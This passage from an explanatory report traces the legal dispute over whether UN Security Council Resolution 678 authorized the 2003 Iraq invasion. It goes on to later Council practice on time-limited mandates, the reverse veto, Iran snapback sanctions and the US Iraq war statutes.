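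The Council later neither condemned nor approved the invasion. In Resolution 1511 of October 2003, it authorized a multinational force to take "all necessary measures" in Iraq, granting a new permission rather than relying on Resolution 678.

### Kofi Annan's statement

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, warned ten days before the invasion that military action outside the Council "would not be in conformity with the Charter". When a BBC interviewer pressed him in September 2004 on whether the war had been illegal, he said that from the Charter's point of view it had been. He thought the Council should have decided the consequences of Iraq's non-compliance in a second resolution. He did not analyze the text of Resolution 678 or explain when its authorization had ended.

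Annan's opinion binds nobody, and neither did Boutros Boutros-Ghali's remark as Secretary-General in January 1993. But the American letter of 20 March 2003 had cited that remark in support of the revival argument, so the United States could hardly dismiss Annan's opinion. The remark was also weaker support than it appeared. Mills and Trapp cite a report that the UN spokesman who delivered it then said that a resolution had not "specifically authorised" the raid. He understood that the states involved felt they had authority under the resolutions as a whole, and he told reporters to ask those states how they interpreted the resolutions.

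### The German case of Major Pfaff

Germany's Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals in military disciplinary cases, examined the argument in the case of Florian Pfaff, a major in the German armed forces. In the spring of 2003, Pfaff refused to continue working on a military software project because he could not rule out that it would help the war in Iraq. A lower court demoted him to captain, but the Federal Administrative Court cleared him on 21 June 2005.

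The judges had to decide whether Pfaff was obliged to obey his orders, and they held that the constitutional guarantee of freedom of conscience protected him. To establish that his conflict of conscience had a serious basis, they considered the war under international law and found grave legal objections to it. In their view, the Council had not authorized the invasion in Resolution 678, 687 or 1441, and the invading states could not rely on self-defence. They had similar doubts about the assistance given by Germany, whose government had opposed the war but let American forces use German airspace and their bases in Germany.

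The court did not formally declare the war illegal, because it could acquit Pfaff without doing so. It also had no authority over the United States or Britain, and neither took part in the case. But its judges were independent and considered the resolutions themselves, which no British court did.

### The British courts

British courts declined to answer the question. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament was the first to ask, in 2002, when it sought a High Court declaration on whether Britain would break international law by going to war on the basis of Resolution 1441 alone. According to JUSTICE's *Iraq the pax Americana and the law* (2015), the campaigners argued that ministers might otherwise misdirect themselves on the law. The judges refused, saying that they did not interpret international texts that did not affect anyone's rights in domestic law, and that a ruling could damage Britain's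 diplomacy.

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, heard two further cases. The defendants in *R v Jones* (2006) had broken into an air base and a military port in early 2003 to obstruct preparations for the war. English law allows people to use reasonable force to prevent a crime, and the defendants claimed they were preventing the crime of aggression. The judges accepted that aggression was a crime in international law but held that it was not one in English law, because only Parliament could make it so. The defence therefore failed whether or not the war was lawful.

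In *Gentle* (2008), the mothers of two soldiers who died in Iraq demanded a public inquiry into whether the government had taken reasonable steps to establish that the invasion was legal. They relied on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. All nine judges rejected the claim, because the right to life did not require a state to be sure a war was legal before sending soldiers to fight.

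Lord Bingham wrote leading opinions in both cases without giving his view of the war. In November 2008, after he had retired, he said that the invasion was "a serious violation of international law" if the Council had not authorized it (quoted in UKSC Blog's *Iraq war was illegal Dutch panel rules*). According to Al-Dosari's *Analysis of the UK's Legal Basis for Military Action in Iraq*, he also complained that Lord Goldsmith had given "no hard evidence" of Iraqi defiance serious enough to justify force. Lord Steyn, another retired law lord, called the war illegal. The views of such senior judges deserve attention, but both men gave them in public remarks, without first hearing the government's lawyers.

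The decision in *Jones* still blocks criminal cases. In 2017 the High Court relied on it when it refused to let a former Iraqi general privately prosecute Tony Blair, Jack Straw and Lord Goldsmith for aggression.

### The Davids Commission

The Netherlands supported the invasion politically but contributed no troops to it. The American government still listed it as a coalition member, according to Wasaweb, a website that reproduces some of the Dutch inquiry's conclusions in English. Coalition membership is therefore a poor guide to which governments would have defended the war as legal.

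In January 2009 a Dutch newspaper revealed that the foreign ministry's lawyers had judged the war unlawful in a memorandum of April 2003. This fits badly with Straw's statement to Goldsmith in February 2003 that Dutch government lawyers considered Resolution 1441 a sufficient basis. The prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, then asked Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, to investigate how the government had made its decisions on Iraq. Davids chose the other members of the inquiry himself. Statewatch's *Dutch Iraq inquiry a slap on the wrist for the government* describes them as leading historians, diplomats and legal experts, some opposed to the war and others more hawkish.

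The commission reported on 12 January 2010 that the resolutions of the 1990s "did not constitute a mandate" for the invasion. It acknowledged that Resolution 1441 was ambiguous in places, but found that the resolution "cannot reasonably be interpreted" as letting individual states use force without the Council's authorization. The Dutch government had often said that a second resolution was politically desirable but not legally necessary. The commission thought this position hard to uphold and concluded that the war had "no sound mandate under international law". It also found that the government had known that international law did not permit a war for regime change, according to The Irish Times' *Dutch backed an 'illegal' Iraq invasion, inquiry finds*.

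The commission denied that Goldsmith's reading was reasonable at all, a harsher verdict than finding that he had preferred the weaker of two plausible readings. Its conclusion about the 1990s also meant that there was no authorization for Resolution 1441 to revive.

The commission was not a court, and its conclusions did not bind even the Dutch government. JURIST's *Netherlands inquiry finds Iraq invasion lacked legal mandate* (2010) reported that Balkenende rejected its criticism. Within days, under pressure from his coalition partners, he accepted that, given what was known by 2010, a more adequate mandate would have been necessary. DutchNews' *No legal basis for Iraq war, says report* (2010) quotes Philippe Sands, a British international lawyer who had given evidence to the commission, as saying that nobody else had independently assessed the war's legality. The German judges had assessed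 it five years earlier, though only to settle an officer's disciplinary case.

### The Iraq Inquiry

The British Iraq Inquiry, chaired by the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, was set up to establish what had happened and what lessons the government should learn. It took seven years and published its report on 6 July 2016. The inquiry expressed no view on whether the war was legal, a question Chilcot said only "a properly constituted and internationally recognised Court" could resolve. The report added that none of the inquiry's members was legally qualified, although an eminent international lawyer had advised them. The Davids Commission was not a court either, but it gave an opinion on the war's legality, so the British members could have done the same and chose not to.

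The Iraq Inquiry found the circumstances in which the government had arrived at its legal basis "far from satisfactory". Much of the criticism concerns Blair's statement of 15 March 2003 that Iraq had committed further material breaches. The Inquiry could not tell what specific grounds he had relied on. He neither asked for nor received considered advice on the evidence. The letters between his office and Goldsmith's did not mention the weapons inspectors' views, which Goldsmith had called highly significant a week earlier. The report concludes that senior ministers should have examined the question together, on the basis of formal advice, and reported to the Cabinet before it endorsed the war.

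The Cabinet received only the text of Goldsmith's short parliamentary answer. Gordon Brown, the chancellor, and Clare Short, the international development secretary, had not seen the advice of 7 March. None of the ministers who had read it asked why Goldsmith's view had changed. According to the Inquiry, he should have been asked for written advice explaining the legal basis and the risk of a court challenge.

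These findings weaken the British case even if Resolution 678 could revive. By Britain's own argument, it revived only if Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity, and the government never properly tested whether Iraq had failed. Ministers had also said they were acting to uphold the Council's authority. The Inquiry rejected this political claim, and Chilcot said that without majority support, Britain was "undermining" the Council's authority.

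### The argument's defenders

Some prominent academics supported the revival argument. JUSTICE names Christopher Greenwood, then at the London School of Economics and later a judge of the ICJ, and Ruth Wedgwood among the leading academics who supported the war. Greenwood thought that restoring peace and security had to mean more than liberating Kuwait, and added that states could have freed Kuwait anyway in collective self-defence.

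Orakhelashvili replies that in 1990 the Council had identified only one breach of the peace, the invasion of Kuwait, so reversing that invasion would restore the peace. Greenwood's point about self-defence is also not enough to support his conclusion, because governments had good reason to want the Council's permission even if it added only certainty.

Orakhelashvili also doubts that the coalition could have marched on Baghdad without a new decision if Iraq had rejected the disarmament terms in April 1991. He argues that if a collective decision suspended the use of force, only another could restart it. Greenwood's supporters can answer that Resolution 678 was already the collective decision required, so the dispute again depends on whether its permission survived the ceasefire.

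John Yoo defended the war in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2003 on two independent grounds, the Council's resolutions and anticipatory self-defence, both of which he had used in his Justice Department opinion. In the same set of articles, Thomas Franck, who had written about the legal basis of Resolution 678 in 1991, rejected the claim that the Council had authorized the invasion.

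Carl Gardner, a British lawyer, made a more modest defence in 2010 on his blog, Head of Legal. He disclosed that he had worked for Goldsmith from 2005 to 2007, though not on the war. He thought the invasion was neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful, but considered revival the better view. Like the State Department's lawyers, he argued that the Council had defined a further breach in advance, and he found nothing in Resolution 1441 that gave it exclusive power to decide whether one had occurred. He thought critics relied too heavily on the words "assessment" and "consider".

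Gardner also noted that Elizabeth Wilmshurst, who resigned from the Foreign Office over the war, had accepted the revival argument for the bombing of 1998. She later called that argument "strained", but her objection in 2003 rested on the wording of Resolution 1441. Some of the war's best-informed opponents therefore thought that the Council had kept the next decision for itself in 2002, not that Resolution 678 had expired in 1991. This makes it harder to dismiss the revival theory as an invention of 2003, but it does not support the argument's last step, that states could use force without a further Council decision.

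### The 37 submissions and the balance of opinion

In the summer of 2010 the Iraq Inquiry invited international lawyers to analyse the government's legal arguments. It asked how to interpret resolutions, whether Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441 together authorized force, and whether, as Goldsmith had claimed, a "reasonable case" was a sufficient basis for going to war. The Inquiry published 37 submissions with its report.

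Many of the lawyers reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Mills and Trapp thought Resolution 678 covered only Kuwait's liberation, so they considered the meaning of Resolution 1441, which they called a "difficult and perhaps intractable issue", irrelevant. The Law Gazette reported that the Solicitors International Human Rights Group similarly told the Inquiry that Resolution 678 gave no "open-ended authority" to enforce later resolutions. Christian Henderson and the Oxford lawyers focused on what the Council still had to decide after November 2002. Al-Dosari added that even a revived permission would have covered only the force needed to correct the breach.

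In *Submission on the UK's legal basis for military action in Iraq*, Philip Allott, an emeritus professor at Cambridge, questioned how the Inquiry had framed the problem. He pointed out that interpreting resolutions can show only whether the Council authorized the war. Whether the war was lawful in general depends on a wider and bitterly disputed body of law on the use of force. The distinction is correct, but it offers Britain little help, because its government relied only on the Council's authority in 2003.

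Lawyers who object to a war are more likely to write to an inquiry about it, so the submissions do not show what share of the profession objected. The same is true of the protests of March 2003, when sixty law teachers at Scottish universities petitioned the Scottish Parliament and a group of international law professors warned Blair in a letter to *The Guardian* that war without clear authorization would undermine the rule of law. The submissions and protests do show that opposition was substantial.

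Three accounts of legal opinion make it fair to call the revival argument a minority view among academic lawyers, at least in Britain, though they do not establish how small the minority was. Mills and Trapp wrote in 2010 that the government's analysis was "very much a minority view among international lawyers". openDemocracy's *Whatever you say Gordon war was illegal* claimed that "virtually every international lawyer" rejected Goldsmith's conclusion, but it is an opinion piece and offers no count. Goldsmith himself told Blair that academic commentators did not widely accept the argument. His remark is the most persuasive of the three because he had no reason to understate support for an argument he was about to use.

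### Weakness and bad faith

The Davids Commission found that no reasonable reader could accept the official interpretation of Resolution 1441. This is a judgement about the text, and does not by itself show that Dutch or British ministers were lying, because people can sincerely believe a weak argument. To show bad faith, a critic needs evidence of what the ministers thought or what they tried to make others think.

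On that second question, the Iraq Inquiry found that the Cabinet "was not misled" on 17 March 2003. It also rejected Short's suggestion that the letters between Goldsmith's office and Downing Street were a "side deal". But it found that ministers should have known about the legal uncertainties. Blair said after publication that the report should "lay to rest allegations of bad faith, lies or deceit", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Iraq inquiry slams Blair over legal basis* (2016). Cameron (2016), in *2016 Statement on the Chilcot Inquiry*, told Parliament that Chilcot did not question Blair's belief, but he was speaking about the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, not the law.

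Sands read the same report differently. In *A grand and disastrous deceit*, published in the London Review of Books, he conceded that the report does not explicitly allege lying or manipulation, but thought its facts allowed that inference. He himself charged that the parliamentary answer "did mislead", because it gave the impression that Goldsmith had advised that the war was unequivocally lawful. He called the answer the product of "calculated manipulation".

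The first half of that charge is well supported, because the answer left out Goldsmith's doubts and the Inquiry's finding about the Cabinet does not cover Members of Parliament. The charge of calculation requires more evidence. Goldsmith changed his mind after long discussions with people who had negotiated the resolution, and Gardner later found the same conclusion persuasive based on the text. The pressure on Goldsmith to give a clear answer gives reason for suspicion, but the Inquiry did not find that he disbelieved the answer he gave.

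### A question without a judgment

No court with authority over the United States, Britain or Australia has ruled on whether Resolution 678 permitted the invasion. Iraq's later governments, which depended on the coalition, did not take the matter to the International Court of Justice, and the General Assembly never asked that court for an advisory opinion. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, but the *Report of the Inquiry*, by an unofficial inquiry into the conduct of the war, explained that it could not yet try anyone for aggression and that the United States had not joined it. The court's member states activated its power over aggression in 2018, but not for earlier wars.

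No binding decision obliges the three governments to admit a violation or pay compensation, and they can still maintain that the war was lawful. But states settle most questions of international law without a judge, by looking at texts and at how other governments respond. The argument did badly by that measure, since many states protested, the independent bodies that examined it in Germany and the Netherlands rejected it, and Britain's chief law officer had doubted it for months.

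No government appears to have justified a new war with the revival argument since 2003. When the United States began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014, it cited the collective self-defence of Iraq. Britain defended its 2018 strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites as humanitarian intervention. This is only modest evidence that governments have abandoned the argument, because few later crises have involved an old authorization to use force, a ceasefire and several breaches of its terms.

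The Council's later drafting provides better evidence. In 2006 it began including a sentence that Resolution 1441 had lacked. Resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, stated that "further decisions will be required" for any additional measures. Resolution 1718, adopted that October in response to North Korea's nuclear test, used the same words.

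## 1991 to 2026: time limits, snapback and the closing of old mandates

The Council can keep states from reading an authorization of force into a sanctions resolution by stating that further decisions will be required. Such a statement does not affect a permission the Council has already granted without an end date, as it did in Resolution 678. Unless that permission has expired because its purpose was achieved, the Council needs a new vote to end it, and the states that rely on it may be able to block that vote.

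### The reverse veto

David Caron, an American international lawyer, examined this power to block the end of a measure, known as the reverse veto, in "The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council" (*American Journal of International Law*, 1993). Its effect depends on whether the members who want to end the measure or those who want to continue it have to win the next vote.

An open-ended authorization of force continues until the Council members who want to stop the operation pass a resolution to end it. If the mandate instead expires after a year and the fifteen members disagree about whether the operation should go on, those who want to continue must pass a new resolution.

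| What members want after a year | Open-ended mandate | One-year mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 want to stop; one permanent member wants to continue | Continues: the resolution to end it gets 14 votes and a veto | Ends: renewal gets one vote |
| 8 want to stop; 7 want to continue | Continues: the resolution to end it is one vote short | Ends: renewal gets 7 votes |
| 7 want to stop; 8 want to continue | Continues: the resolution to end it gets 7 votes | Ends: renewal is one vote short |
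| One permanent member wants to stop; 14 want to continue | Continues: the resolution to end it gets one vote | Ends: renewal gets 14 votes and a veto |

In all four cases, the open-ended mandate survives and the one-year mandate lapses. An expiry date therefore leaves the veto as strong as before, but the veto now helps members who want the mandate to end instead of those who want it to continue.

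The sanctions on Iraq worked the same way. The Council had imposed them without an end date, so the United States could veto any attempt to lift them, even if other governments argued that Iraq had earned some relief. In November 1997 President Clinton said that they would be there "until the end of time or as long as he lasts", meaning Saddam Hussein.

Caron proposed writing a special voting rule into the original resolution, so that a stated majority could end the measure even if permanent members objected. Each permanent member would accept the rule once, when it let the resolution pass. The Council has not adopted this as a general practice. It has usually set an expiry date instead, which is simpler.

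### How mandates changed after 1990

Niels Blokker, a Dutch international lawyer, found in "Is the Authorization Authorized?" (*European Journal of International Law*, 2000) and in later work that the Council did not issue another authorization as broad as Resolution 678. After governments complained about the lack of control over the Gulf operation, the Council tended to define the task more closely, limit its duration and ask for more reports.

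The Council tightened its authorizations in stages. In December 1992, Resolution 794 authorized all necessary means in Somalia to establish a secure environment for relief work. The Council set no end date but asked for a first report within fifteen days and regular reports after that, so that it could decide when UN peacekeepers should take over. In June 1994 it limited a French-led operation in Rwanda to two months. In December 1995 it planned to end the authorization for the NATO-led force in Bosnia after one year, subject to a review, and asked for reports at least monthly. In 1997 it authorized an Italian-led force in Albania for three months and required reports at least every two weeks.

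Resolution 1244, of June 1999, is an exception to the trend. It set up the international presence in Kosovo for a first term of twelve months, after which the presence would carry on "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". The mandate is open-ended in practice, because any of the Western permanent members could veto a decision to end it. NATO's force in Kosovo has therefore never needed a renewal.

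The practice is nevertheless common enough that lawyers call it the norm. According to a summary of a recent book on authorizations, carried by the law bookseller Wildy, these resolutions have no prescribed format, but the Council overwhelmingly places "time or functional limits" on them and imposes reporting duties.

In Iraq itself the Council wrote a mandate very different from Resolution 678. It adopted Resolution 1546 unanimously on 8 June 2004, as the occupying powers prepared to hand authority to an interim Iraqi government. The multinational force received authority to take "all necessary measures" to contribute to security and stability in Iraq. Letters annexed to the resolution described its tasks, which included combat against insurgents, internment and the search for weapons, so the work was hardly narrow. Paragraph 12 limited its duration in three ways:

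- The Council would review the mandate after twelve months, or earlier if Iraq asked.
- The mandate would expire when Iraq completed the political process set out in the resolution, which was to produce an elected constitutional government by the end of 2005.
- The Council declared that it would terminate the mandate earlier if the Iraqi government requested it.

The United States also had to report to the Council every three months on the force's behalf. The promise of early termination was the weakest of these controls, because ending the mandate early would presumably have required a vote that the United States or Britain could have vetoed. But neither could extend the mandate without the votes of eight other members. The Council extended it three times, in Resolutions 1637, 1723 and 1790, each time at Iraq's request and to the end of a calendar year. It lapsed on 31 December 2008, and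 American troops stayed on under an agreement with Iraq. Since then, nobody has had reason to argue about whether Resolution 1546 still permits force.

### Citing Article 41

The Council took another precaution in its sanctions on North Korea and Iran by citing Article 41, which is limited to measures short of force. In Resolution 1718, adopted against North Korea in October 2006, it acted under Chapter VII while "taking measures under its Article 41". In Resolution 1737, adopted against Iran that December, it cited Article 41 directly. These citations made it harder for a government to claim that either resolution permitted an attack.

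China and Russia, with the Iraq war in mind, had pressed for this wording, which is more precise than a general disclaimer. In the preamble to Resolution 1929, the Iran sanctions resolution of 2010, the Council stressed that nothing in it "compels" states to go beyond its scope, including by using force. That word alone would leave room to argue that states are still permitted to use force, but the resolution's reference to Article 41 rules out that reading.

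The precaution also shaped later bargaining over North Korea. An American draft of September 2017 would have let states use all necessary measures to stop and search ships listed by the Council's sanctions committee. In the adopted text, Resolution 2375, the Council called for inspections on the high seas only with the consent of the ship's flag state.

A citation of Article 41 limits only the resolution that contains it. It does not revoke a permission granted elsewhere or affect the right of self-defence. For example, Article 41 resolutions do not remove the 1950 recommendation on Korea.

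### Haiti, Gaza and the Strait of Hormuz

In October 2023 the Council authorized a Kenyan-led security mission in Haiti. Sievers and Daws (2023) recorded the authorization in *Multinational Security Support mission in Haiti as latest Council authorization*, an addition to their handbook on Council procedure. The mission was too small to contain the armed gangs, and on 30 September 2025 the Council replaced it with a larger Gang Suppression Force.

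The mandate for Haiti in Security Council *Resolution 2793 (2025)* is close to the opposite of Resolution 678 in form. The Council acted under Chapter VII and authorized participating states to take "all necessary measures", but for "an initial period of twelve months". It listed the force's tasks, among them operations against gangs and the protection of ports, hospitals and schools. It capped the force at 5,550 people, including 50 civilians. The force's special representative had nine months to present a strategy with "benchmarks towards an end-state", and the resolution also requires quarterly reports. The Secretary-General had three months to report on benchmarks and dates for Haiti's own authorities, so that they could eventually take over.

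The Council still did not take command of the force. A group of seven governments, including the United States, Canada and Kenya, gives it strategic direction and selects its commander. The old objection about national control therefore remains, although that control now involves more formal procedure.

China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and the other twelve members voted in favour (UN, 2025). Duval (2025), in *New UN Resolution on Haiti*, wrote that people had feared Chinese and Russian opposition until the last minute. The same three abstained a year later, when the mandate was about to expire. Resolution 2829 of 29 September 2026 extended it for only six months, to 31 March 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026). The Council also asked for progress reports every six months. Infobae's *El Consejo de Seguridad prorroga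 seis meses la misión contra pandillas* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to speed up the deployment of personnel who had still not arrived. The mandate will therefore need another vote before the force has had much time at full strength.

The Council allowed a longer period for Gaza in Resolution 2803, which it adopted on 17 November 2025 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution endorses President Trump's plan for ending the war. It authorizes states working with the Board of Peace, a new transitional administration, to set up a temporary International Stabilization Force and to use "all necessary measures" to carry out the force's mandate. The board and the force "shall remain authorized until Dec. 31, 2027", subject to further action by the Council.

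The reverse veto lets the United States block any attempt to end the Gaza mandate before that date, but China or Russia could block a renewal beyond it. The other limits are looser than in Haiti. The force's list of tasks ends with "such additional tasks as may be necessary" to support the plan, and the Board of Peace, which oversees the operation, also submits the six-monthly reports. The Council did not expressly invoke Chapter VII, which leaves some room for argument about the legal basis, as did its failure to cite a specific article in 1990.

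Narrow wording does not guarantee a mandate either. In spring 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Bahrain proposed a resolution to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. According to PBS's *Russia and China veto watered down UN resolution*, the first draft would have authorized "all necessary means". After China, France and Russia objected, the sponsors changed this to "all defensive means necessary". They then removed the authorization and confined the text to the strait, according to Millennium Post's *Russia, China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening Hormuz*. Eleven members supported this version, but China and Russia vetoed it on 7 April.

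The final draft only encouraged states to coordinate efforts "defensive in nature, commensurate to the circumstances", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *China and Russia veto UN resolution on protecting Hormuz shipping*. Resolution 665, which the United States took as permission to stop Iraqi tankers in 1990, had used similar wording. That precedent gave governments some reason to doubt that the new text was harmless.

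### What expiry dates cost

A permanent member can end an expiring mandate by vetoing its renewal, even for reasons unrelated to the danger on the ground. UN peacekeepers had been posted in Macedonia since the early 1990s to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading there. In February 1999 thirteen Council members voted to extend the mission, but China vetoed the extension. China said that the situation had stabilized, although most observers pointed to Macedonia's recognition of Taiwan a month earlier. The mandate ended on 28 February. Within weeks NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, and refugees from Kosovo were crossing into Macedonia. The peacekeepers had no mandate to wage war, but a permanent member could just as easily veto the renewal of a time-limited authorization to use force.

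More often, the need for renewal gives a permanent member leverage. The European Union's force in Bosnia needs a Security Council vote each year to renew its mandate. In 2021 Russia let the renewal pass only after the sponsors removed references to the High Representative, the international official who oversees Bosnia's peace settlement and whose authority Russia disputed.

The effect is clearest when one part of a sanctions regime expires and the rest does not. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that investigated violations needed annual renewal. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to come up for regular renewal, and in March 2024 it vetoed the panel's extension. The sanctions remained in force, but the UN lost its main source of evidence about who was breaking them.

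These losses are a serious objection to short mandates, especially when a threat outlasts the agreement that produced the mandate, but they are not a reason to prefer Resolution 678. When a mandate lapses, a state facing an armed attack keeps its right of self-defence, and a government that wants foreign troops can invite them, as Iraq did after 2008. An expiry date also cannot settle what a mandate allows while it is in force. In the case of Libya, for example, governments disputed the purpose of the 2011 authorization rather than its age.

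### Snapback: a revival clause in writing

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had eight participants: Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, without having to win Russian and Chinese votes a second time. The solution, known as snapback, is in paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the agreement:

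1. A participating state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of commitments under the agreement.
2. The Council must vote within thirty days on a draft resolution that would *continue* the relief from sanctions. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council adopts the draft, the relief continues.
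4. If it does not, the provisions of six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, as they did before 2015. No further vote is necessary.

The drafters used the reverse veto deliberately. Once a state gave notice, sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to prevent it, and a permanent member that wanted them back could veto that draft. Russia and China could vote for the draft but could not veto the return of sanctions. CFJC Today's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran ‘snapback’ sanctions ahead of deadline* describes the process as "designed to be veto-proof". The power to restore sanctions was to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

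The snapback clause was detailed but still left room for dispute about who could invoke it. The United States was the first to try, in August 2020. It had left the agreement in 2018 but claimed that it was still a participant because Resolution 2231 named it as one. Thirteen Council members, including Britain and France, disagreed, and the Council's president took no action on the notice. Sergei Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, had opposed the claim by citing the ICJ's Namibia opinion, in which the Court said that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship.

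France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had remained in the agreement, gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the deadline. They cited Iran's enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. On 19 September the Council voted on the draft to continue sanctions relief. According to the UN account of the meeting, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained.

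A week later Russia and China proposed postponing the matter by extending Resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026. The draft failed, again by four votes to nine with two abstentions. A draft with only four votes fails without a veto, although Anadolu Agency's *US, UK, France veto UN Security Council resolution to delay 'snapback' sanctions* (2025) called the result a veto in its headline. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on Saturday 27 September. That was midnight GMT, so some accounts give the date as 28 September.

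### Why Russia and China rejected the result

Russia and China maintain that snapback never happened. They argue that the three European governments' notice was invalid because they had broken their own commitments under the agreement and had not exhausted its procedure for resolving disputes. China's representative blamed the United States for leaving the agreement, which in his view left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. If the notice was invalid, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the Iranian nuclear issue left the Council's agenda.

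Britain replied that the procedure requires only a notice from a participant, and the text supports this. Paragraph 11 depends on what the notifying state *believes*, and does not make the notice conditional on that state's own good conduct or on a prior ruling. In paragraph 10 the Council only "encourages" participants to use the agreement's dispute procedure. The unclean hands argument was much stronger against the United States in 2020, because it had openly left the agreement.

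The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored and put the Iran sanctions committee's website back online, but the committee has not worked normally since. According to the UN's summary of a Council meeting on 9 June 2026, Russia called the Secretariat's position "erroneous and unlawful" and forced a procedural vote on whether to hold the meeting. Vetoes do not apply to such votes, and the Council voted eleven to two to proceed, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The American representative complained that two members were blocking the committee's regular report.

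On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the Iran sanctions. Russia and China vetoed the draft (China Daily, *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN*, 2026), which received eleven votes in favour (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). On the Western view of the law, the reverse veto now protects the sanctions, because Russia and China cannot repeal them without American, British and French consent. But extending the experts' mandate required a new decision, which Russia and China could veto.

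The snapback mechanism in Resolution 2231 is an explicit revival clause. Paragraphs 11 and 12 specify who may start the process, how long it takes, what the Council must vote on, what happens if the vote fails and which provisions return. Supporters of the revival argument over Iraq had to infer all of this from Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441, and the United States and Britain reached different conclusions about who could find a breach.

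The written snapback clause narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. In 2003 governments disputed whether any mechanism for revival existed, whereas in 2025 they disputed whether three states had correctly used an existing one. Most of the Council accepted that they had. The clause also restores only sanctions, because the Council adopted paragraphs 11 and 12 under Article 41, and nothing in the restored resolutions permits a state to attack Iran.

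A similar clause for the use of force would be riskier. Snapback gives great power to the participant that uses it, and a permanent member could start the process and then veto the draft resolution that would stop it, even if the other fourteen members supported that draft. Governments that reject restored sanctions can refuse to apply them, as Russia and China have done, but a state that believes it has regained permission to bomb another country can act without their cooperation.

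### Did the Council ever end Resolution 678?

The Council never added an expiry date to Resolution 678 and has never repealed paragraph 2 by name. Instead, it has gradually removed most of the obligations that the paragraph could have been used to enforce.

In Resolution 1762 of June 2007, the Council began by ending the mandates of UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency to search for banned weapons in Iraq. In Resolution 1859 of December 2008, it decided to review its Iraq resolutions from August 1990 onwards, with the aim of restoring the country to the "international standing" it had held before them. The review would have been a natural occasion to deal with the permission to use force, but it produced a series of narrower decisions.

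On 15 December 2010 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1957, which terminated the weapons, missile and civil nuclear measures in paragraphs 8 to 13 of Resolution 687, the ceasefire resolution. The United States and Britain had claimed to enforce these disarmament duties in 2003. The duties no longer bind Iraq, so it cannot commit a material breach of them, even on the most generous version of the revival argument. Two other resolutions adopted that day dealt with Iraq's oil revenues and the remains of the oil-for-food programme.

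Fry's theory was that the permission stayed valid until Iraq had met every demand in Resolution 686. On 27 June 2013 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2107, which terminated three of those demands, on detained civilians, stolen Kuwaiti property and prisoners of war. Fry's best evidence of Iraqi default concerned the stolen property. The Council asked the UN mission in Iraq to follow up the remaining cases of missing people and property, and left Iraq and Kuwait to cooperate without the threat of enforcement. Even if the "remain valid" clause was still in force after twenty-two years, little was left to enforce under it.

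War damages took longer to settle. Iraq paid $52.4 billion through a UN compensation commission. In Resolution 2621, of February 2022, the Council recognized that Iraq had met its obligations and closed the commission.

The Council has not withdrawn its guarantee of the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and the ceasefire is still in place. It has also never declared that it has restored "international peace and security in the area", the second purpose of Resolution 678. A lawyer who thinks, as John Yoo did in 2002, that only an express repeal can end an authorization could still argue that the one in Resolution 678 remains in force.

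Although the Council has never formally ended Resolution 678's authorization of force, it is hard to argue that the authorization is still in effect. Under the rule Christopher Greenwood stated, such an authorization also ends when its purpose is achieved, and this one's purpose has been achieved. Kuwait has been free since 1991, Iraq no longer has the government the Council confronted, and the Council has ended the disarmament and compensation duties it imposed after the war.

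There may be a simple reason why nobody has repealed Resolution 678. Governments that believe the permission ended with the ceasefire would weaken their position by voting to repeal it now, because a repeal would imply that it was still in force. Those that relied on it in 2003 would gain nothing from a repeal and might reopen an old argument. Any permanent member could also veto one. Congress did explicitly repeal the United States' own Iraq war statutes in 2025.

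## 1991 to 2025: the American laws tied to Resolution 678 and their repeal

An American president who wanted to attack Iraq needed a justification under international law, such as Resolution 678. Whether the president also needed approval from Congress was disputed, because the American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war but makes the president commander in chief. Congress passed two laws authorizing force against Iraq, in January 1991 and October 2002, and both referred to Resolution 678. Neither law had an end date, and Congress did not repeal them until December 2025.

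### Public Law 102-1

President George H. W. Bush had sent more than 500,000 troops to the Gulf before he asked Congress for its support on 8 January 1991. Four days later, the House of Representatives approved the measure by 250 votes to 183 and the Senate by 52 to 47, with most Democrats opposed. Bush signed it on 14 January as Public Law 102-1. He said that neither his request nor his signature changed the executive branch's view of the president's own power to use force.

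The text, printed in the U.S. Code under *War and National Defense*, authorizes the president to use the armed forces "pursuant to" Resolution 678 "in order to achieve implementation of" eleven earlier resolutions. Congress listed by number the same resolutions that the Council had recalled in Resolution 678. The president first had to report that peaceful means had not secured Iraq's compliance and would not. Bush sent that report on 16 January.

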